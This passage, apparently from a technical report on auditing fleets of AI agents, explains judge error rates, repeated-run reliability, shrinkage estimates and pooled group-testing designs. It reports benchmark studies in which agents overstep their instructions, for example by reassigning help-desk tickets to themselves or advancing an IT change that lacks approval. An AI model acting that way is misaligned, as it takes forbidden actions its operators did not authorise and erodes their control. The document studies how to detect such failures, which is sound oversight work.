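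Planted faults may be easier to detect than natural ones, or detectable for the wrong reason. Zhao, Li and colleagues tested methods for auditing agents in *CatchBench* (2026), partly on records with planted faults. In one of their six sources of agent configurations, the permission the task needed was always listed first. A rule based only on position found all 510 unnecessary permissions without a false alarm, though it would be useless elsewhere. They also set five conditions for trusting planted faults, including that a method using only information about how the faults were made cannot find them easily, and that humans confirm the faults are real. Neither of their two sets of planted faults met all five.

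The other method is to have people review a sample of the test's verdicts. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) did this for a judge that decides whether hacking agents stayed within their instructions. In each of its 30 tasks, an agent must find a secret code that it can reach only by doing something forbidden, such as reassigning a help-desk ticket to itself. Submitting the code proves a violation. A script found violations this way in 227 of 1,440 runs with such restrictions, and the judge flagged 331 of the other 1,213.

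The researchers measured the judge's errors twice. In the first check, five people labelled 100 runs, and the majority found violations in 74. The judge flagged all 74 (100% sensitivity), but also nine of the other 26 (65.4% specificity). In the second check, one expert labelled 50 flagged and 50 unflagged runs from the main experiment without seeing the judge's verdicts. The expert confirmed 36 of the 50 flags and found no violations among the unflagged runs.

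The second specificity is 90.5%, calculated as 0.727/(0.727 + 0.273 × 0.28). The calculation weights the two halves of the sample because flagged runs made up 50% of the sample but only 27% of the runs the judge had examined. Without weighting, the specificity would be 50 out of 64. The estimated sensitivity is again 100%, but finding no violations in 50 unflagged runs is still compatible with violations in up to 5.8% of all unflagged runs. At 5.8%, the judge's sensitivity would be about 82%.

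Caldwell and colleagues used the second set of error rates in the Rogan–Gladen formula, which raised the estimated share of runs in which Claude Opus 4.8 kept to its instructions from 70.0% to 77.4%. For a weaker model, Trinity, the judge had flagged 9.3% of the runs it examined, slightly less than the 9.5% expected from false alarms alone. Under the correction, all 16 flags therefore count as false, although some may well be real.

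In these checks, 89% and 72% of the judge's flags were correct, but violations were common in both samples. If a test of whole agents had the same error rates and 3% of the fleet were failing, the probability that a flagged agent was failing would be 8% using the first specificity and 25% using the second. Sampling error in the expert's 36 out of 50 alone means the second figure could be anywhere from roughly 18% to 35%.

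Human labels also contain errors. The five annotators were unanimous on only 68 of the 100 runs, and eight of the judge's nine false alarms were on runs that one or two of them had also flagged. When Zhang and colleagues had two people independently label 80 conversations, one marked 15 as defective and the other nine, with eight in common. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that when labels contain errors, a judge's measured error rates describe its agreement with the annotator rather than its accuracy. The paper gives a correction for known human error rates, but the correction assumes that humans and judges err independently given the true answer. The overlap between the judge's false alarms and the annotators' disagreements makes that doubtful.

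Error rates can also change between the calibration and the audit, since a judge calibrated on one model may make different mistakes on another. Sensitivity also depends on how the auditor runs the test. A single run will often miss an agent that fails only occasionally, and a joint test of several agents may miss one that an individual test would catch. If there are no suitable calibration data, Edwards and colleagues suggest repeating the calculation over a range of plausible values and discarding combinations that don't fit the observed share of flags. For example, if an auditor flags 2% of a large sample, the specificity can hardly be as low as 0.95.

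## Separating a few bad systems from a fleet that fails occasionally

An agent that fails only occasionally will usually pass a single run. So far, each agent has counted as either failing or sound, but real agents often fall in between. A failure rate, the probability that a given agent fails on a single run, describes them better.

Recall the two fleets of 1,000 agents in which 3% of all runs fail. In the first, every agent fails 3% of the time, and in the second, 30 agents always fail. If the auditor runs each agent once, both fleets produce about 30 failures. If the auditor runs each agent twice, the average results are quite different:

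| Result of two runs | Every agent fails 3% of the time | 3% of agents always fail |
|---|---|---|
| Both fail | 0.9 agents | 30 agents |
| One fails | 58.2 agents | 0 agents |
| Neither fails | 940.9 agents | 970 agents |

The difference matters to anyone who uses one agent regularly. An agent in the first fleet has a 16% chance of completing 60 runs without failing, while 97% of agents in the second fleet never fail. The second operator can fix the problem by switching off the 30 bad agents, but the first has to improve every agent because removing individual ones doesn't help.

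### What repeated runs add

A randomly chosen agent fails its first run with a probability equal to the fleet's average failure rate, however much the rate varies between agents. Running each agent once can therefore reveal only the average. For this reason, a researcher who observes each person once can't tell Imrey and Dawid's two populations of offenders apart.

Medical researchers face the same limit when they ask whether a drug works for only some patients. Senn (2014) argues in *Responder despondency* that with one reading per patient, researchers can judge only the average response. *Response heterogeneity* describes the remedy, a trial in which every patient receives both the drug and the placebo more than once. Such trials are rare because they are long, expensive and sometimes unethical, and they assume that each treatment wears off before the next one starts.

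Agents are easier to test repeatedly, but the last condition applies to them too. An agent with a memory may behave differently on its second run because of what happened on the first. Restoring the same saved state before each run avoids this.

Two runs per agent are enough to measure how much the failure rates vary. An agent with failure rate p fails both runs with probability p², so the share of agents that fail twice estimates the average of p². Subtracting the square of the average rate gives the variance. The variance is 0.0009 − 0.03² = 0 in the first fleet and 0.03 − 0.03² = 0.0291 in the second, a standard deviation of 17 percentage points.

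Tian, Kong and Valiant (2017) prove a general version of this in *Learning Populations of Parameters*. With t runs per agent, the distribution of results depends only on the fleet-wide averages of p, p² and so on up to the t-th power. If two fleets have the same averages, the auditor cannot tell them apart, however many agents are tested.

Suppose that in one fleet 100 agents fail 30% of the time and 900 never fail. In another fleet of the same size, eight or nine agents always fail and the rest fail 2.2% of the time. Both fleets have an average failure rate of 3%, and if each agent runs twice, about nine agents in each fleet fail both times. If each agent runs three times, about three agents in the first fleet fail all three times, compared with eight or nine in the second.

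### How many agents can have a high failure rate

The average alone still limits the number of very bad agents. If a share s of the fleet has a failure rate of at least r, those agents contribute at least s × r to the average, even if all the others never fail. Therefore

share of agents with a failure rate of r or more ≤ average failure rate / r.

Markov's inequality uses the fleet's average failure rate to limit how many agents can have a high rate, however the rates are distributed. If the average is 3%, at most 10% of agents can have a rate of 30% or more, at most 6% can have a rate of 50% or more, and at most 3% can fail every time. The limit is weak for mildly unreliable agents, since up to 60% of the fleet could have a rate of 5% or more.

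An auditor who has only an upper bound on the average failure rate can use that bound in place of the average. If 100 randomly chosen agents each complete one run without failing, the 95% upper bound on the average failure rate is 2.95%, so at most 9.8% of agents fail in 30% or more of their runs. The slightly lower finite-fleet figure of 28 agents in 1,000 no longer applies, because an agent that passed once may still fail later.

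The 10% limit cannot be improved without repeated runs, since a fleet with 100 agents that fail 30% of the time and 900 that never fail reaches it exactly. With two runs per agent, agents with a failure rate of at least 30% fail both runs with a probability of at least 9%, so their share of the fleet is at most the expected share of double failures divided by 0.09. If every agent fails 3% of the time, the expected share of double failures is 0.09%, and the limit is 0.09%/0.09 = 1%.

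In practice, the auditor has to estimate the share of double failures. If one of 1,000 audited agents fails twice, the 95% upper bound on that share is 0.47%, and the limit rises to 5.3%, which is still about half the limit from the average alone.

### Agents that do damage on some runs

*No Task Fails Every Time* introduced the benchmark AgentRelBench in August 2026 to test whether harmful behaviour is consistent from run to run. Agents carry out 20 tasks in simulated customer-service and IT-support systems. The benchmark resets the database before every run and compares its contents before and after the run. A run counts as damaging if the agent made an irreversible change that the task did not authorise.

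Across 2,128 runs with nine models, no model did damage on every run of a task. The highest rate in the main tests was 12 runs out of 16. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the two most capable models tested, did damage on only one task. That task asks the agent to advance an IT change that lacks a required approval, and the right response is to do the rest of the work and leave the change alone. Opus 4.6 did damage in five of 32 runs.

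At that rate, a single run misses the problem 27/32 = 84% of the time. The probability that k runs all miss it is (27/32)^k, which is 5.6% for 17 runs and 4.7% for 18, so the auditor needs 18 runs to bring it below 5%. However, the 95% interval for the rate is 5.3% to 32.8%, and the auditor would need 56 runs at the low end but only 8 at the high end.

The results in *No Task Fails Every Time* support the conclusion that one or a few test runs before deployment cannot certify an agent that takes actions. They do not support the paper's broader conclusion that testing before deployment cannot certify such an agent, because an auditor who sees 59 clean runs on a task can be 95% confident that the agent's failure rate on it is at most 5%.

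An operator also cannot learn from the results how common always-failing agents are. The tasks were designed to produce the intermediate rates of damage needed to study consistency. In the part of the study that tested its hypotheses on new models, only five combinations of model and task produced any damage. None of the five always failed, but that is compatible with up to 45% of such combinations always failing.

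More importantly, these combinations are not separately deployed systems, because AgentRelBench varies only the model and the task.

A deployed agent also usually does many kinds of task, and its failure rate is an average over them. If all 20 tasks came up equally often, Opus 4.6 would do damage in about 0.8% of its runs. Mistral Small would do damage in 8.1% of its runs overall, although its rates on three of the tasks were 75%, 63% and 25%. To estimate the rate in ordinary use, an auditor should therefore draw each run from the agent's usual mix of tasks. Finding the worst task requires repeating each task separately.

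### How much real systems differ

Intraclass correlation measures where a fleet lies between the two examples. For repeated runs, it is the variance in failure rate between agents divided by the total variance of single-run results. It is 0 if all agents have the same failure rate and 1 if each agent either always or never fails.

With two runs per agent and an average failure rate m, the auditor can estimate it by counting the agents whose two results differ:

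intraclass correlation = 1 − (share with differing results) / [2m(1 − m)].

The intraclass correlation is 1 − D/E, where D is the share of agents whose outcomes differ between two rounds and E is the share that would differ if all agents had the same failure rate. *ComponentBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate computer interfaces, ran GPT-5 mini twice on 278 tasks. It passed 52.5% of the tasks in each round, but 17.3% of the tasks had a different outcome the second time. If every task had been equally hard, about 50% would have differed, so the intraclass correlation is about 0.65. The pass rate stayed the same because as many tasks went from pass to fail as from fail to pass.

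Other studies also find large differences between tasks. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems and found intraclass correlations from 0.59 to 0.95. On average, a model's five runs all passed or all failed on about 80% of the problems. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports an intraclass correlation of 0.78 for one agent, but of the 24 tasks this agent passed at least once, it passed only 12 every time. In AgentRelBench, the intraclass correlation for damage was 0.21 across 100 combinations of model and task.

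These figures mostly describe how one model's results vary between tasks, but someone auditing a fleet needs to know how systems vary on the same work. The closest data come from Wiedmann and colleagues, who ran 432 agent configurations five times each. Differences between configurations accounted for 46% of the variance in scores among genuine attempts and 39% among all runs that finished. The rest came from variation between repeat runs of the same configuration.

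Their completion rates show the spread more directly. On a task that involved estimating the distance of galaxies, 76% of runs finished within the time limit. If all configurations had shared that rate, 26% of them would have finished all five runs and fewer than one of the 432 would have finished none. Instead, 55% finished all five and about 22 configurations finished none. The remaining 40% finished only some of their runs, so the fleet contained both configurations that failed consistently and ones that failed occasionally.

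The spread in a company's fleet could be smaller or larger. It could be smaller because the researchers deliberately varied how much the agents were told, how long they could run and which model they used, while a company may configure its agents more uniformly. A configuration that failed in all five of its runs may not always fail, since at 95% confidence its failure rate could be as low as 55%.

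### Estimating one agent's failure rate

Suppose agent 417 fails two of its ten runs in a fleet with an average failure rate of 3%. Its observed rate is 20%, but some agents will fail twice in ten runs by bad luck. *Understanding Variation in Sets of N-of-1 Trials* describes the same problem for a doctor with a little information about one patient and much more about others. The doctor should use the others' results if there is no data on the patient, but those results hardly matter after a very long series of observations on the patient. In between, a weighted average of the patient's results and the others' can do better than either alone.

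The beta-binomial model that Hald used for lots provides the weights, with agents in place of lots and independent runs in place of items. If the beta distribution of failure rates has mean m and the agent fails k of n runs, its estimated rate is

(w × m + k) / (w + n).

Here w is the prior weight, the number of runs that the fleet's average counts for. Moving an individual estimate towards the fleet's average in this way is called shrinkage. The prior weight is high when agents are alike and low when they differ, and it is related to the intraclass correlation by

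intraclass correlation = 1/(w + 1).

If the agents are much alike, with a prior weight of 50, agent 417's estimated rate is (1.5 + 2)/60 = 5.8%. If they differ widely, with a prior weight of 2, the estimate is (0.06 + 2)/12 = 17%. The same record can support different decisions, because the probability that the agent fails in more than 10% of its runs is roughly 10% in the first case and 70% in the second.

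| Failures in ten runs | Estimated rate, agents alike (w = 50) | Estimated rate, agents differ widely (w = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 4.2% | 8.8% |
| 2 | 5.8% | 17.2% |
| 5 | 10.8% | 42.2% |
| 10 | 19.2% | 83.8% |

Tian and colleagues give an extreme example with coins. If someone tosses each of many coins twice and each of the four possible sequences occurs for a quarter of the coins, almost all the coins must be fair. A coin that landed heads both times still has close to a 50% chance of heads, although its observed rate is 100%.

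The auditor can estimate both m and w from the fleet's results by choosing the values that make the observed counts most probable. In a fleet of 1,000 agents with ten runs each, about 756 agents have no failures when w = 50, compared with 885 when w = 2, although the total number of failures is about 300 in both cases. These two fleets are fairly easy to tell apart. It is harder to tell the fleet with w = 50 from a fleet of identical agents, in which about 737 would have no failures.

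Shrinkage can produce badly wrong estimates when a beta distribution does not fit the fleet. With w = 50, an agent that fails ten runs out of ten gets an estimate of only 19%. Under that model, the probability of such a record is less than one in ten billion, so seeing even one is strong evidence that the model is wrong. The fleet may consist of many similar agents and a few broken ones, which a single beta distribution cannot describe well.

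Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, deal with this by combining up to four beta distributions, choosing the number based on the data. They tested the method on AI models solving mathematics and science questions. They used five runs per question to predict results over 60 runs, including the probability that all 60 succeed. On a set of 3,600 questions, the average error was 1.4 percentage points, compared with 13.7 when they used each question's observed success rate directly. On small sets of about 30 questions, the error was still 5 to 7 points.

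They also applied the method to prompts instead of questions, which is closer to estimating how separately configured systems differ. With the same limited data, it recovered the spread of scores more accurately than a comparable method on all three benchmarks. However, their model does not account for some questions being harder for every prompt, and agents in a fleet could similarly fail together when they face the same difficult tasks.

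The auditor can also drop the beta distribution and choose whichever distribution of rates makes the results most probable, whatever its shape. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters* (Vinayak, Kong and colleagues, 2019) shows that in a large fleet with few runs per agent, the error of this estimate is at most proportional to 1/t, where t is the number of runs per agent. If the auditor instead lists the agents' observed rates, the error shrinks only in proportion to 1/√t, so halving it takes four times as many runs.

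When the prior weight is uncertain, the auditor can report a range. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) calculates an agent's expected failure rate under a set of priors and gives the lowest and highest results. For two failures in ten runs, prior weights between 2 and 50 would give a range of 5.8% to 17%. This range reflects only the choice of prior, not the uncertainty from having just ten runs.

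More runs are the best remedy. In early tests for AgentRelBench, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B each did damage in three of eight runs on the task with the missing approval. In later batches of 16 runs, Qwen did damage once and Llama 12 times. Differences in how providers served the models may explain part of this gap. Still, shrinkage could not have distinguished the two models after eight runs, because their records were identical.

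### More agents or more runs

An auditor with a fixed number of runs can test many agents briefly or a few agents thoroughly. For estimating the average failure rate, more agents are better. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, derive the relevant formula for one agent tested on many tasks, and it also holds for many agents. With N agents drawn from a much larger fleet and R runs each, the variance of the estimated average is

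(variance between agents + average variance within an agent / R) / N.

Extra runs reduce only the second term, while extra agents reduce both. An auditor who treats all N × R runs as independent will therefore overstate the precision of the result. In Milletarì and Kundu's simulated example with 20 tasks and 20 runs per task, this mistake makes the standard error 2.9 times too small. Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026) also caution in *SimVerity*, a study of smart-home agents, that repeated trials on one deployment are not independent deployments.

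The table shows ways to spend 1,000 runs on a large fleet with an average failure rate of 3%.

| Plan | Standard error, agents alike (w = 50) | Standard error, agents differ widely (w = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 agents, 1 run each | 0.54 points | 0.54 points |
| 500 agents, 2 runs each | 0.54 points | 0.62 points |
| 200 agents, 5 runs each | 0.56 points | 0.82 points |
| 100 agents, 10 runs each | 0.59 points | 1.08 points |
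| 20 agents, 50 runs each | 0.76 points | 2.25 points |

One run each gives the most precise average, but it assumes that adding an agent to the audit costs nothing. In practice, someone has to obtain access, copy the agent's settings and prepare a safe test environment. Zhou and colleagues work out the best number of runs when each new test problem has a cost of its own. Applied to agents, with the beta-binomial model's prior weight, their formula becomes

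best number of runs per agent = √(w × cost of adding an agent / cost of one run).

If adding an agent costs as much as ten runs, the best number of runs per agent is four or five when agents differ widely and about 22 when they are alike. The exact number is not critical, because precision changes little near the optimum. On Zhou and colleagues' programming problems, unlimited repetition would narrow the median model's confidence interval by only 14%. They conclude that the main reason to repeat runs on their benchmark is to measure how much results vary between runs, and they recommend a pilot with two or three runs per problem.

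Auditors can look for persistent failures with fewer runs if they run every agent once and rerun only those that fail. An agent that passed its first run cannot fail twice in two runs, so this method finds the same double failures as running every agent twice. For each fleet of 1,000, it takes about 1,030 runs instead of 2,000, and it finds about one double failure in the first fleet and 30 in the second. *Uncertainty about Uncertainty* (2019) studies this kind of adaptive sampling for coins with unknown biases, where the results so far determine which coin to toss next.

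Pooling the two rounds overstates the fleet's average failure rate, because agents that fail get extra runs. In the fleet with 30 always-failing agents, the two rounds produce 60 failures in 1,030 runs, or 5.8%. The auditor should therefore estimate the average from the first round alone. The beta-binomial estimate for each agent remains valid if it uses all of that agent's runs, including the failure that led to the retest.

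Retesting only the agents that fail the first round also misses many that fail at intermediate rates. If 100 agents fail 30% of the time and the others never fail, about 30 of the 100 fail the first round and the rest are never retested. If the grader repeats its mistakes, repeated flags do little to raise the probability that a flagged agent really fails.

Someone who depends on agent 417 should use the runs to test that agent. Without any assumptions about the fleet, it takes 99 independent clean runs to be 95% confident that its failure rate is at most 3%. Testing all 1,000 agents this way would take 99,000 runs. Information about the fleet can reduce the number needed for a good estimate. If agents differ widely (w = 2), four clean runs lower the estimated rate for an agent from 3% to 1%, because most agents in such a fleet hardly ever fail. If agents are alike (w = 50), the same reduction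 takes 100 clean runs.

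## Finding failing systems with pooled tests

If ten of 1,000 agents are failing, testing each agent separately uses 990 tests on agents that work. In 1943 Robert Dorfman proposed a way for the US Army to screen conscripts for syphilis with fewer tests. A laboratory would mix blood samples from several men and test the mixture. A negative result cleared every man in the pool with one test, and after a positive result the laboratory would test each man separately. Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett (2026), in *Group Testing*, trace a branch of mathematics to this idea.

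A pool might be several AI agents whose outputs go through one joint check. We first assume that every agent is either failing or sound, and that a pool tests positive exactly when it contains at least one failing agent.

### Dorfman's scheme

Suppose each agent is failing with probability p, independently of the others, and the auditor uses pools of g agents. The pooled test costs each member 1/g of a test. The pool is negative only if all g members are sound, which has probability (1 − p)^g. Otherwise every member needs a test of its own. The expected number of tests per agent is therefore

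1/g + 1 − (1 − p)^g.

With p = 1% and g = 11, the expected number of tests per system is 0.091 + 0.105 = 0.196, or 196 tests for a fleet of 1,000. About 91 of these are pooled tests, and about 105 are single tests on the members of the nine or ten pools that come back positive.

Larger pools need fewer tests in the first round but are positive more often. *A strategy for finding people infected with SARS-CoV-2* (2020) shows that when failures are rare, the best pool size is close to 1/√p, where p is the share of agents that fail, and testing takes about 2√p tests per agent. If the failing share falls to a quarter, the number of tests therefore only halves.

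| Failing share | Best pool size | Tests per 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 32 | 63 |
| 1% | 11 | 196 |
| 3% | 6 | 334 |
| 5% | 5 | 426 |
| 10% | 4 | 594 |
| 20% | 3 | 821 |
| 30% | 3 | 990 |

Pooling saves tests only if the share of systems that fail, p, is below about 31%. For pools of g systems, it beats single tests only if (1 − p)^g is greater than 1/g, which means that p must be below 1 − (1/g)^(1/g). Among whole numbers, this limit is highest at g = 3, where it is 30.7%. *Pooled testing and its applications in the COVID-19 pandemic* (2021) states that pools of two are never the best choice in Dorfman's scheme.

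### The counting limit

There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose ten failing agents from 1,000. Each test has two possible outcomes, so T tests can produce at most 2^T different sets of results. The auditor can be certain of identifying the failing agents only if every choice of ten leads to a different set of results. Since 2⁷⁷ is about 1.5 × 10²³ and 2⁷⁸ is about 3.0 × 10²³, the auditor needs at least 78 tests. For k failing agents among N, the auditor needs at least log₂ C(N, k) tests.

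Accepting a small risk of error hardly lowers the number of tests needed. If all sets of ten failing systems are equally likely, the chance of identifying the right set with T tests is at most 2^T / C(N, k). This bound is 57% for 77 tests and less than 0.5% for 70.

Dorfman's scheme uses two and a half times as many tests as the limit because most of its tests provide little information. When 1% of systems are failing, a pool of 11 systems is negative about 90% of the time, so a negative result is largely predictable. A test is most informative when both outcomes are equally likely, which would take a pool of 69.

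### Halving

An auditor who can wait for each result before choosing the next test can get close to the limit by repeatedly splitting positive pools:

1. Test a pool. If it is negative, clear all its members.
2. If it is positive, test half of it.
3. If that half is positive, continue with it. If it is negative, clear it and continue with the other half, which must contain a failing agent.
4. When only one agent is left, it is failing. Remove it and return to step 1 with the members of the pool that are still uncleared.

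Finding a failing agent in a pool of 64 takes seven tests, one of the whole pool and six of successive halves. A fleet of 1,000 makes 16 such pools, and each also needs one negative test to clear its remaining members. With ten failing agents, the total is at most 10 × 7 + 16 = 86. If the auditor began with the whole fleet in one pool, the total could reach 111, because tests of very large pools are almost certain to be positive and so provide little information.

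The drawback is the number of rounds. Even if the auditor works on all 16 pools at once, a pool with one failing agent can take eight tests in a row, which is slow if each test takes hours. As a compromise, the auditor can test pools of 25, split the positive ones into pools of five, and then test each member of the positive pools of five individually. This takes three rounds and about 134 tests. *Multi-stage Group Testing with (r,s)-regular design Algorithms* (2025) analyses schemes of this kind, and notes that the number of rounds the tester will accept restricts the choice of pool sizes.

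Adaptive testing also helps at somewhat higher failing shares than Dorfman's scheme. The auditor tests two agents together and, if the pair is positive, tests one of them. If that agent passes, the other must be failing. If the tested agent fails, the other goes back to the untested group. This procedure saves tests on average up to a failing share of about 38%. Above that share, no scheme beats single tests. Malinovsky and Albert (2014) credit this result to Peter Ungar in *A note on the minimax solution for the two-stage group testing problem*.

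### Pools fixed in advance

If the auditor chooses all the pools beforehand, every test can run at the same time. Each agent then has to be in several pools, so the combined results point to the failing agents. In this example, six pools cover ten agents, and a 1 means the agent is in the pool. Agents B and E are failing, but the auditor does not know this.

| Pool | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J | Result |
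|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Negative |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Negative |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Positive |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Positive |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Positive |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Positive |

The simplest algorithm for reading the results is COMP (combinatorial orthogonal matching pursuit), which clears every agent that appears in a negative pool and flags the rest. Pool 1 clears A, C, F and I, and pool 2 also clears D, H and J, so COMP flags B, E and G. G is a false alarm, because each of its pools contains a failing agent. COMP never misses a failing agent, since a failing agent cannot appear in a negative pool.

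DD (definite defectives) begins by clearing the same agents. It then looks for positive pools with only one uncleared member, which must be failing. In pool 3, A, D and J are cleared, so DD labels B as failing. Pools 4, 5 and 6 each have two uncleared members, so DD can't identify any more failing agents from them. It treats E and G as sound, although E is failing. All of DD's errors are missed failures like this one, because it labels an agent as failing only when the results prove it.

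Pool 5 is positive and does not contain B, so the auditor can tell that DD's list is incomplete and that E, G or both must be failing. Testing E and G individually shows which, for a total of eight tests instead of ten. Without a second round, it is safer to use COMP's list to decide which agents to investigate and DD's list to decide which to shut down.

### How many pools COMP and DD need

Aldridge and colleagues give the number of pools for very large fleets in which the number of failing agents grows more slowly than the fleet. In an efficient design, every agent joins about the same number of randomly chosen pools, and about half of the pools are positive. For the algorithm to identify every agent correctly with high probability, the approximate numbers are:

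- COMP: k ln N / (ln 2)²
- DD: the larger of k ln(N/k) and k ln k, divided by (ln 2)².

For ten failing agents among 1,000, the formulas give 144 pools for COMP and 96 for DD. Using an independent random draw to decide whether each agent joins each pool takes about 31% more pools, because some agents end up in too few. When more than about √N of the N agents are failing, DD with the efficient design needs the fewest pools possible for a fixed design.

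These formulas leave out terms that still matter in a fleet of 1,000. Suppose the auditor randomly divides the fleet into 20 pools of 50, and does this r times. If ten agents are failing, a given sound agent shares a pool with at least one of them in 39.7% of divisions. COMP therefore wrongly flags an average of 990 × 0.397^r sound agents. After 11 divisions, or 220 pools, this average is below 0.05, so COMP classifies every agent correctly at least 95% of the time. By a rough calculation, DD meets the same standard with eight divisions, or 160 pools.

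At this size, COMP in one round therefore needs more tests than Dorfman's two rounds. Adding a second round of single tests greatly reduces the number that overlapping pools require. After four divisions (80 pools), about 25 sound agents remain uncleared along with the ten failing ones. Testing these 35 individually brings the total to 115 and removes all errors. *A strategy for finding people infected with SARS-CoV-2* reports a similar figure for a design with pools of 35, about 0.12 tests per person when 1% are infected.

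Tolerating a few errors also reduces the number of pools needed. If COMP is allowed a number of false alarms that is small compared with k, ln N in its formula becomes ln(N/k), and 144 pools become 96. *Optimal Non-Adaptive Group Testing with One-Sided Error Guarantees* (2025) notes that this tolerance usually doesn't change how the number of tests grows but can reduce the constant factor considerably. Requiring certainty increases the number of pools. For COMP to be right for every possible set of ten failing agents, a fixed design needs at least 105 pools, and this minimum grows with k². The general constructions that Aldridge and colleagues describe need many more.

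### When pooled tests make mistakes

Suppose the pooled test has the same error rates as the single test in the earlier example, with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.95, and all errors are independent. With pools of 11 and a failing share of 1%, Dorfman's scheme now uses about 219 tests. As in two-stage screening, a failing agent must be flagged twice to be identified, so the scheme finds 6.4 of the ten on average and raises about six false alarms. Testing every agent once would find eight on average but raise about 50 false alarms. *Is Group Testing Ready for Prime-time in Disease Identification?* (2020) notes that sensitivity generally falls further with each additional stage.

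Test errors affect halving more, because one wrong result sends the search into the wrong half. With these error rates, if one agent in a pool of 64 is failing, the search reaches it only about 36% of the time.

The strict rules of COMP and DD are also fragile. Suppose each pool's result has a 5% chance of being wrong, whether the correct result is positive or negative. A failing agent in 11 pools then has a 43% chance of at least one false negative, in which case COMP clears it. A false positive can similarly cause DD to label a sound agent as failing.

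The noisy version of COMP replaces the strict rule with a threshold, and clears an agent only if enough of its pools are negative. In the design with pools of 50, about 5% of a failing agent's pools test negative, compared with 59% of a sound agent's. With 27 divisions instead of 11, the auditor can clear an agent if at least six of its 27 pools are negative. The chance of any mistake in the whole fleet is then below 4%. The noisy version of DD clears agents with the same kind of threshold, then labels an agent as failing only if it is the sole uncleared member of enough positive pools.

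The 27 divisions take 540 pools, about two and a half times as many as with perfect tests. Pooling still saves many tests, because single tests make mistakes too. To reach the same accuracy in one round of single tests, the auditor would have to test each agent seven times, for 7,000 tests in all. Both figures assume that errors are independent and that a pool of 50 is as easy to judge as one agent.

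In theory, noise need not cost so much. If each result is wrong with probability ρ, a test provides at most 1 − h(ρ) bits of information, where

h(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ).

If a fraction ρ of test results are wrong, the minimum number of tests rises by a factor of 1/(1 − h(ρ)), where h is the binary entropy function. An error rate of 1% requires 9% more tests, 5% requires 40% more, and 11% requires twice as many. For ten failing agents among 1,000, a 5% error rate raises the counting limit from 78 tests to about 109.

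*Exact Thresholds for Noisy Non-Adaptive Group Testing* (2024) calculates exactly how many pools two common random designs need if the auditor uses the results as well as possible. When few enough agents are failing, both designs approach the theoretical minimum as the fleet grows. The threshold rules need more pools because they classify each agent separately. Belief propagation makes better use of the same results by repeatedly updating each agent's probability of failing based on the others in its pools. In simulations by Aldridge and colleagues with 500 items, ten of them defective, and 5% noise, it needed the fewest tests of the five methods compared, and noisy COMP needed the most.

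If the share of failing agents stays the same as a fleet grows and the tests are noisy, the number of tests per agent must grow with ln N for the whole list to be right, because each additional agent is another chance for a mistake. An auditor who can wait for more than one round can use an adaptive design. Aldridge and colleagues report that Hintze and colleagues worked out the exact growth, which is much slower for adaptive designs, and that three rounds are enough to achieve it. Early pools produce an approximately correct list, and later rounds use repeated tests to check it.

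### Choosing a design from an upper bound

The best pool size depends on the share of agents that fail, which the auditor does not know. If 100 agents sampled from the fleet of 1,000 all pass, the upper bound on the failing share among the 900 untested agents is about 3%, while the expected share under the rule of succession is about 1%. Pools of six are best at 3%, but they waste tests if the true share is much lower.

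Malinovsky and Albert choose the pool size that minimizes the worst-case number of extra tests. For each size, they calculate how many more tests it is expected to need than the best size for the true share of failing systems, then take the largest difference over all shares up to the bound. Pools that are too small need the most extra tests when almost nothing is failing, and pools that are too large need the most at the bound. The method gives a pool size of 21 for a bound of 1%, 11 for a bound of 5% and 8 with no bound. The same calculation for a bound of 3% gives 13.

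This table shows the expected number of tests per 1,000 agents for three pool sizes, including cases where the true share exceeds the bound.

| True failing share | Pools of 6 | Pools of 13 | Pools of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 173 | 90 | 63 |
| 1% | 225 | 199 | 306 |
| 3% | 334 | 404 | 654 |
| 10% | 635 | 823 | 997 |
| 20% | 905 | 1,022 | 1,030 |

With perfect tests, setting the bound on the number of failing agents too low means Dorfman's scheme needs extra tests, but it stays accurate because every member of a positive pool still gets its own test. Even if every pool is positive, the scheme uses only one more test per pool than testing every agent individually. A low bound does more harm to a one-round design. If an auditor plans 11 divisions of the fleet into pools of 50, expecting at most ten failing agents, but 30 are failing, COMP flags all 30 and about 67 sound agents. DD identifies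 hardly any of the 30, because almost every positive pool has several uncleared members.

The next table compares the designs with perfect tests. The figures for halving are maximums and the others are averages or fixed totals.

| Design for 1,000 agents | Rounds | Tests, 10 failing | Tests, 30 failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dorfman, pools of 11 | 2 | 196 | 377 |
| Pools of 25, then 5, then single tests | 3 | 134 | 289 |
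| Four divisions into pools of 50, then single tests | 2 | 115 | 476 |
| Halving, pools of 64 | Many | 86 | 226 |
| COMP, 11 divisions into pools of 50 | 1 | 220 | 220, with about 67 false alarms |

Overlapping pools with a second round need the fewest tests of the two-round designs if the estimate of ten failing agents is right, but they need more than Dorfman's scheme if 30 are failing. Three rounds work fairly well in both cases. A one-round COMP design would need about 640 pools to be safe for 30 failing agents, for example 16 divisions into pools of 25. An auditor who is unsure of the bound and can wait for results should therefore plan at least two rounds.

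Past results can help set the pool size. *Optimal Dorfman Group Testing for Symmetric Distributions* (2023) describes a medical testing programme that switched between pools of five and eight, based partly on the previous week's infection rate. At an infection rate of 1.7%, the pools of eight covered 4.59 people per test. Dorfman's formula predicts 3.96, but it assumes infections are independent, and those in the programme were correlated.

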